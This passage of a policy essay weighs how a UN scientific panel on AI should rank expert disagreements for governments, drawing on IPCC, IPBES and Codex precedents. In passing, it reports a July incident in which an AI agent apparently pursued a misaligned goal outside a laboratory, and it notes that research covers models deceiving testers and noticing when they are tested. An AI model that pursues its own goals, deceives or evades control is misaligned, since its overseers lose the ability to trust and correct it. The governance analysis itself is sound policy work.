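The brief does report a disagreement about the worst outcomes. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote it as saying that some experts consider outcomes like human marginalisation or extinction "plausible", that others dismiss them as "highly unlikely", and that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood is available.

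If those words described the accident in the earlier example, only one of the three governments could make much use of them. Experts who said 0.5% and experts who said 2% might all call the accident highly unlikely, yet the importer should adopt the ban only if the second figure is right. The host has a similar problem with "plausible", which covers both 20% and 60%. Only the adopter's threshold falls between the figures called highly unlikely and those called plausible. The brief may be right that nobody has a reliable estimate, but it could still have given the range of experts' figures, with a warning that little evidence supports them.

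Policymakers often deal with this kind of uncertainty by appealing to the *precautionary principle*, which says that when serious harm is possible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a similar view of uncertainty. Its press release says the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The panel leaves decisions about prevention to governments, and the brief reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options without recommending any of them.

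Without a reliable estimate of the risk, a government's decision depends largely on which burden of proof it applies. It will do nothing if it waits for proof that the risk is above its threshold, and it will adopt the ban if it requires proof that the risk is below the threshold. Precaution is easier for the importer, which would waste 50 million euros if no accident was coming, than for the host, which would waste 600 billion. The host therefore has good reason to ask for more evidence before it acts, although its neighbours may not want to wait.

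Tucker and colleagues think the brief examines the wrong question. They see the breach as a failure of corporate conduct and security, and argue that existing liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without appeal to a contested account of catastrophe. In decision-analysis terms, they are saying that the dispute about extinction is not a crux for deciding whether to hold a developer responsible. That seems right for liability, since a court can order a company to pay for the damage it did in July whatever the chance of extinction is.

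But the brief also notes, in a passage Tucker and colleagues quote, that applying liability to advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to cover. How much those questions matter depends on the government. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government would not relieve AI companies of liability, according to Hindustan Times, and American courts can hold American developers liable. A country that imports AI gets less protection from the same law if its courts can't reach the developer. It may depend more on whether technical safeguards work, a question Tucker and colleagues would like the panel to spend less time on.

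The two sides still disagreed after the incident. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, describes the affair as part of a long campaign by OpenAI to present its technology as dangerous and therefore powerful. Others, including Bengio, see it as the first time that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside a laboratory. In its press release, the panel accepts part of the sceptics' account, saying the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It adds the graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

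That disagreement affects a decision that nearly every government will face. Developers can often reduce ordinary failures, such as wrong answers caused by missing knowledge or a misread request, by making a system more competent. But when a system is misaligned, greater competence can make the problem worse, according to the passages of the brief that Common Dreams reproduces. If the July failures were ordinary ones, a ministry that is unsure about using agents in its hospitals should perhaps wait for a better model, but if they came from misalignment, waiting for a more capable model could increase the danger. Even a government that hosts no developer and has no opinion about extinction therefore needs an account of that dispute.

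### Whether a fast brief makes omissions cheap

Supporters of a short report can point to the brief as evidence that leaving something out does little lasting harm. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and the panel published the brief less than nine weeks later. The panel had also promised in its July report to update its work throughout the year. If assessors can fix an omission that quickly, they have less reason to maintain hundreds of entries that nobody may ever need.

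With the same invented costs, nine weeks without an account would cost 4.5 million euros instead of 13 million. Keeping an entry wouldn't save all of that, because the panel would still need time to add what the incident had revealed. If an existing entry let the panel publish in four weeks instead of nine, it would save 2.5 million euros. Under the rule for keeping disputes, the entry would then be worth keeping if the dispute had more than a 0.8% chance of becoming decisive. Fast briefs therefore justify dropping many of the least likely disputes, but not one with a 1.5% chance.

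Earlier work may also have helped the panel move quickly. The brief builds on the preliminary report, which had already covered deceptive behaviour, models' ability to detect when they are being tested, and the difficulty of controlling agents.

Nine weeks can be too long. The bill on shutting down AI systems came the same week as OpenAI's disclosure, and Perrigo dates the companies' letter on open-weight models to the Friday of that week, 59 days before the brief. Congress doesn't usually pass a bill in two months, so the brief could still inform the votes. But the companies had already made their case to officials who had no independent account of the dispute to compare it with. Some decisions are also hard to reverse. For example, a government that allows a company to release a model's weights can't get the copies back if it changes its mind after reading the brief.

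Choosing a subject for a brief also brings back the problem of weights. Tucker and colleagues' first objection is that the panel picked this incident out of all those it could have examined. The attack on Hugging Face was already famous when the panel started writing. If a small country's health ministry has to choose a model for clinics whose patients speak a minority language, it will get no press conference and probably no brief, and its officials will have to make do with whatever the assessors kept on record.

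## Who may rank disagreements on behalf of many governments

Suppose a couple, a bank and a conservation officer share the cost of a short survey of an old house. The surveyor has room to explain only two disputes properly, and her clients disagree about which two. She knows more about the building than they do, so they have good reason to believe what she says about its condition. But her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide that the bank's loan matters more than the officer's protection order. She would have a much better claim to make that decision if the clients had agreed beforehand how she should choose.

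Philosophers often distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe what someone says, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to accept what someone decides. A panel of AI experts can earn theoretical authority by knowing the research. It also needs some practical authority to rank disagreements for nearly two hundred governments, because any ranking puts some governments' decisions ahead of others'.

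### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Research on environmental assessments suggests what makes governments use them. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues drew on several cases, including the management of North Atlantic fisheries. They describe an assessment as *salient* to a user if it bears on a decision she faces, *credible* if she thinks the evidence and reasoning are sound, and *legitimate* if she thinks the process was fair and took account of the interests and values of people like her. Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson developed the idea in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), which found that assessments gain influence with an audience that considers them salient, credible and legitimate.

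A report can have all three qualities for one government and only two for another. Cash and colleagues also describe thresholds and trade-offs. A government that thinks the process was rigged may ignore even a highly relevant report, and efforts to improve one quality can damage another.

Ranking disagreements could make a report more salient to some governments and less legitimate to others. In the earlier example, 120 importers, 60 adopters and 5 hosts are deciding whether to ban untested AI agents. If the panel ranks disputes by the money at stake, it will put the hosts' dispute first. The first page will then be useful to the five hosts but not to the 120 importers, who will also learn that the panel gave them less weight because they are small or poor. An unranked catalogue would give nobody grounds to complain about the order, but few officials would reach the entry they needed.

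The trade-off between salience and legitimacy isn't inevitable. If the panel asked the importers what they were deciding and wrote an entry for them, they might find the report both more salient and more legitimate. But the hosts might then suspect that diplomacy had influenced the science, which would make the report somewhat less credible.

This research is limited because it relies largely on case studies, in which researchers reconstruct why people used a report, and because influence is hard to measure. It also concerns users' perceptions, which do not establish whether a panel has any right to rank disagreements. A panel could become popular and influential by ranking first whatever suited the most governments.

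### How existing bodies choose questions and wording

Nobody designed the existing assessment bodies to rank disagreements, but their rules for choosing questions and settling the wording are useful precedents.

Governments commission an IPCC report and approve an outline drafted by experts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes what happens next. Governments and other organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors try to reach agreement by argument and do not vote. If they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probability scales, and they may describe alternative interpretations. After outside experts and governments have reviewed the drafts, governments meet to approve the summary line by line. Authors attend and can resist wording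 that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

IPBES, the equivalent body for nature, accepts requests for assessments from governments and environmental treaty bodies, and suggestions from other organisations. A panel of scientists and a bureau sort the requests using published criteria, such as urgency, the amount of existing research and the cost of the work. Governments make the final choice. This is quite close to ranking under a published rule, but it applies to whole subjects. According to Oweke, an IPBES assessment takes about three years and an IPCC cycle six to seven, so both bodies have much more time for consultation than a panel that reports annually.

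The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, separates the two jobs more sharply. Government delegates act as *risk managers* and decide on standards, while independent scientists act as *risk assessors* and estimate the dangers. Under Codex's procedures, the managers should consult the assessors and other interested parties, then set a *risk assessment policy* before the assessment starts. The policy is a written guide to choices that the evidence can't settle. For example, if nobody knows how much milk small children drink in some country, assessors might follow a policy of assuming a high figure, because the managers would rather restrict a harmless residue than allow a dangerous one. The managers can also ask how much different measures would change the risk, but they don't edit the assessors' answer.

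Governments in Codex therefore state some of their values before they know which conclusion those values will favour, but they can still reject the conclusion. In 2012 Codex voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, eight years after its expert committee first proposed limits. The European Union disputed the safety evidence and objected to using drugs to promote growth.

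The International AI Safety Report leaves much more to the experts. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The government says the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on these rules, so advisers nominated by some 30 governments accepted that he could overrule them.

The UN General Assembly adopted the UN panel's founding resolution without a vote and later appointed its members, so the panel has a mandate from far more countries than the Safety Report does. But the resolution let the panel set its own working methods, and governments have not agreed to any rule for choosing which disputes to report. The panel also chooses the subjects of its thematic briefs, according to the United Nations.

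| Body | Who chooses the questions | Who settles the wording | When governments can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, from an outline drafted by experts | Authors for the chapters, governments with authors for the summary | Before drafting, during review and at approval |
| IPBES | Governments, from requests sorted by experts | Authors for the chapters, governments with authors for the summary | When submitting requests, during review and at approval |
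| Codex | Government delegates | The expert assessors | Before the assessment, and afterwards when voting on a standard |
| AI Safety Report | The Chair and writers | The Chair and writers | During drafting, through the advisers they nominate |
| UN panel on AI | The panel, within its mandate | The panel | When setting the mandate and appointing members |

### The figures that governments removed in 2014

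In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on ways to reduce emissions. The draft included figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Some governments objected, and the meeting removed the figures from the summary. The underlying analysis stayed in the report's chapters.

The objection was mainly to grouping countries by income. The UN's 1992 climate treaty gave the heaviest duties to a fixed list of richer countries, and in 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Emissions had recently grown most in upper-middle-income countries, which included China. A chart showing this could be used to argue that those countries should accept new duties.

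The way emissions data are presented can change which country looks responsible, as an invented example shows. A rich country of 100 million people emits a steady 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. A middle-income country of 1 billion people has gone from 3.5 tonnes per person to 7. On a chart of growth, the middle-income country accounts for the whole increase of 3.5 billion tonnes. On a chart of emissions per person, the rich country still emits more than twice as much. Both charts are accurate, but each side in a negotiation would want the summary to print only the one that favors it.

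Three commentaries in *Science* that July interpreted the episode differently. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi regretted the loss of the figures and called for more research into how to group countries. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha thought it too simple to say that politics had overridden science in the deletion, because the choice of income groups had political implications of its own. Edenhofer and Minx, who had helped run the assessment, were more positive about the approval process in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014), and pointed out that the full report remained intact.

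Victor and colleagues seem right that the summary became less useful. But the objecting governments also had a point, since the authors had chosen one contestable grouping before the meeting began. Presenting the data under two or three groupings would probably have been better than either the draft or the deletion. A UN panel that sorted countries into importers, adopters and hosts of AI could expect a similar dispute, especially if the host countries suspected that the label would later carry obligations.

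### The question that governments posed about 1.5°C

Governments had a more constructive influence on the IPCC's special report on warming of 1.5°C. In Paris in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the impacts of such warming and the emission pathways that would limit warming to that level. Small island states had campaigned for the 1.5°C limit for years because they feared that 2°C would make some of their territory uninhabitable. Most research had focused on higher levels of warming, and the request prompted many new studies.

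The report, published in October 2018, found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. A government could use that comparison to decide how hard to press for the lower limit. The request determined what the authors would compare but not their findings.

However, governments may dislike the answer to a question they asked. At the climate conference in Katowice that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait opposed a text that would have "welcomed" the report. The question also influenced what researchers worked on, and some of them doubted that the world could still meet the 1.5°C limit.

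The General Assembly could use the same method with its AI panel. It might ask which expert disagreements bear on whether governments should require tests before an AI model is released, and leave the panel to identify them. The panel would then have a specific decision to work from and an initial list of options. The United Nations notes that the panel may update the General Assembly up to twice a year, so governments already have opportunities to ask. The island states' success suggests that small countries can get a question onto the agenda if they act together, although the island states needed a treaty negotiation to do so.

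### The dispute over government influence on the UN panel

When governments negotiated the UN panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Oweke reports that the bloc of developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role for governments in nominating experts. Countries in the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. They also wanted to keep it at some distance from UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donors' money.

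Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so he took one side in the dispute he describes. He also doesn't claim that they wanted to choose which scientific disagreements the panel reported. The outcome still affects any ranking of those disagreements, because a ministry in a country with few AI specialists has no formal way to tell the panel what decisions the ministry faces, whereas a government that hosts leading developers can usually rely on experts already knowing its concerns.

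There is also a good argument for the northern position. A channel open to 134 developing countries would also be open to the United States and China, which have more diplomats to use it and more reason to influence what the panel writes. Even if the channel were limited to advice, governments could use it to warn experts off a subject.

Governments seem to have some informal influence. At the July launch, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio recalled that at a meeting on 19 June member states had asked many questions about unequal access to AI. When a journalist asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models, he answered that such issues had "motivated the directions we have taken". This influence is acceptable, since a panel that ignored governments' questions would be of little use to them, but readers can't tell whose questions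 had this effect.

Oweke thinks the panel's political legitimacy will depend on whether it is open about how it sets and follows its procedures, makes those decisions with visible independence, and includes diverse perspectives in its reports. He expects its choices before the first full annual report to determine how much authority it has. The coming months are therefore a good time to settle how it will choose which disagreements to report, because changing the rule after a controversial report would look like a concession to whoever complained.

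### What the panel's critics asked for

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements and had not explained how it ranked its topics. They asked why it covered the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk so much more fully than inequality and the widespread harms of existing systems. They observed that this emphasis resembled the research interests of some prominent members. They complained that a reader can't tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgment about importance or just who happened to be on the panel, though they didn't doubt those members' integrity.

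The claim about emphasis is debatable. Four of the eight parts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's main account of the evidence concern the concentration of AI development, unequal access to AI or what countries need to benefit from it. In the later 18-page review of individual domains, about five pages cover human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, and about four cover AI science. Headings and page counts are crude measures, and the first of the eight parts does concern the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing them. But without a published method, neither the critics nor the panel can show whether the balance is right.

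Tucker and colleagues made five proposals, three of which the panel could adopt itself:

- publish how it assesses evidence, chooses priorities and reaches decisions when members disagree, including what counts as a consensus
- publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence people submitted and its responses to expert feedback
- present competing views with the basis for each, in language that shows how strong the evidence is

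The panel's definition of consensus would determine how many members could reject a finding that it still reported. If the panel required agreement from three-quarters of its 40 members, up to ten could dissent, while a nine-tenths rule would allow no more than four. "Broad consensus" could describe either rule, and a government might act differently on a finding with ten dissenters than on one with four.

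The other two proposals concern money and independence, and depend partly on member states and the UN secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want members' declarations of interest published individually, with a standing committee to manage conflicts. The European Medicines Agency already publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. The UN panel's members must disclose their interests, but its report didn't print the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues also want pooled funding and a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. (One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

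The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism about ranking and disagreement. The UN did respond to a separate complaint about the panel's funding. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the newspaper found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. That acknowledgement doesn't explain why one dispute got a page and another didn't. The panel's September brief did record a disagreement about the worst outcomes of losing control of AI, but it didn't give the number of experts who held each view.

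### Letting independent experts rank

One answer is that experts may rank disagreements because they are independent. At the launch, Bengio supported this by distinguishing truth from preferences, which include values and wishes, and said that mixing the two distorts truth. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to separate science from policy. The Berlin meeting supports him, because governments removed the income figures from the summary there, which they could not have done without the power to approve it.

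But experts' independence doesn't determine which governments' decisions they should put first. Suppose two panels each had 40 scrupulous members with no financial interests, but one was mostly labour economists and the other mostly computer security researchers. Each panel might describe every dispute fairly and still rank the disputes quite differently, because each knows more about some decisions than others. No test of the members' honesty would show which ranking a finance ministry in Uganda should prefer. On Bengio's own distinction, choosing whose decisions come first looks like a matter of preference. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) makes the related point that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity reflects political assumptions, even in a panel committed to balance.

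The panel's actual independence is also questionable, since Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Removing them might make the panel more trustworthy, but it wouldn't answer the objection about the two panels.

Supporters can fairly reply that the General Assembly asked these experts to write a report, and every report leaves things out. Governments must have meant to give the panel some discretion, since it would never publish if it had to ask permission for every omission. But the panel's mandate is to document agreement and disagreement, which is very different from deciding that an importer's dispute can wait another year. The less the experts explain their ranking, the harder it is for governments to tell whether they have exceeded that mandate.

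### Letting governments rank

Another view is that only governments may rank disagreements, because they make the decisions and answer for the results. An official knows better than any panel what her minister is considering. Governments submit requests to IPBES in an orderly way, and they chose the question for the 1.5°C report without dictating the answer.

Governments have the most reason to interfere when a disagreement is decisive. A government that hosts a large AI developer may not want an assessment to open with a dispute about whether that developer's safeguards work. If the list of disputes requires unanimous consent, a single objection can remove an entry.

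Suppose 190 governments have to approve a list by consensus, and each has a 1% chance of insisting on removing a particular dispute. If they decide independently, the dispute has about a 15% chance of staying on the list (0.99^190). For a more contentious dispute that each government has a 5% chance of opposing, the chance is about one in 17,000. Real governments act in groups and bargain, which raises these chances. If they formed ten blocs, each with a 5% chance of objecting, the contentious dispute would stay on the list about 60% of the time. But the disputes most likely to be removed would still be the ones that some government found inconvenient.

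A supermajority rule would make this less likely. Before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed such a system in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. It would have a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, and a committee of experts with no current ties to industry or government. The experts would draft the annual report and would normally include every credible position. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds vote. Councils representing industry and civil society could also add footnotes if their members were unanimous.

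Under that system, it would take 27 of the 40 states to delete a dispute, so one embarrassed government could only add a footnote. But the council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report, so 14 states could withhold approval until the experts removed the dispute themselves. Any 27 states could also overrule the experts on a finding of fact. Morse and colleagues accept some political intervention so that governments will support the report and use it. They chose voting over the IPCC's consensus because an annual report leaves little time to negotiate.

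An elected council with 40 seats would also leave out about four-fifths of the 193 UN members at any given time. Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries to have guaranteed seats, which would leave fewer for the rest. A government also may not represent everyone who lives under it. For example, a ministry that uses AI to watch journalists is unlikely to request an entry on whether such systems can be abused.

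### Ranking under a published rule

Governments could also let experts rank under a published rule that others can contest, as long as the full record of disagreements stays available. The existing bodies supply most of the parts. A panel could proceed as follows:

1. Before drafting, it publishes the decisions it will consider and the rule it will use to rank disputes, including the weight it gives to different governments.
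2. Governments and outside groups submit further decisions, as they submit requests to IPBES.
3. The panel applies the rule and publishes a draft ranking with its reasons.
4. Anyone may challenge an entry or an omission, and the panel answers in writing by a fixed date.
5. A government that still disagrees may add a short note beside the entry, but it can't remove anything.
6. The complete record remains public, so that others can apply a different rule to it.

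Under this procedure, the governments that disliked the income figures in 2014 could have added a note or asked for a second chart, but they could not have removed the original. The experts would have had to defend their choice of groups in public, which might have led them to include a second chart anyway.

The strongest objection is that a right to contest a ranking mostly benefits governments with the staff to use it. Suppose the panel has time to examine 20 challenges. Ten governments with large AI teams submit five each, ten smaller ones submit one each, and the rest submit none. If the panel picks among the 60 at random, about 17 of the 20 will come from the ten large teams. If it takes one from each government that submitted any, all 20 will get a hearing. But more than 170 other governments will still have had no influence, and the panel can't assume that those with nobody to read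 the draft agree with the ranking.

The panel could partly make up for this by asking instead of waiting for submissions. It could start with the 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. If two staff members divided the list and spent a day on each country, finding out what its government was deciding and who else to ask there, they would each need 59 working days. That is little work compared with producing an assessment that most of its readers can't use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already plans consultations as it develops its work. It would have to publish what it heard, because otherwise the best-connected governments could still influence the ranking informally.

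Another objection is that the experts do most of the ranking when they choose the rule's weights. Codex suggests letting governments approve the rule while the experts apply it. Governments would then have to argue about weights before they knew exactly which disputes would come first. They might fail to agree, as they did when they tried to write detailed principles for the UN panel. In that case the panel could publish the ranking under two or three sets of weights so that governments could see how much the choice changes it.

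Publishing the rule won't help much if readers stop at the summary, as policymakers did with the IPCC's sea-level range in 2007. The panel would therefore have to change the summary when a challenge succeeds, and should add a note there when one fails. Otherwise the panel could point to the record if accused of hiding something, but the official would be no more likely to find the dispute she needs to know about.
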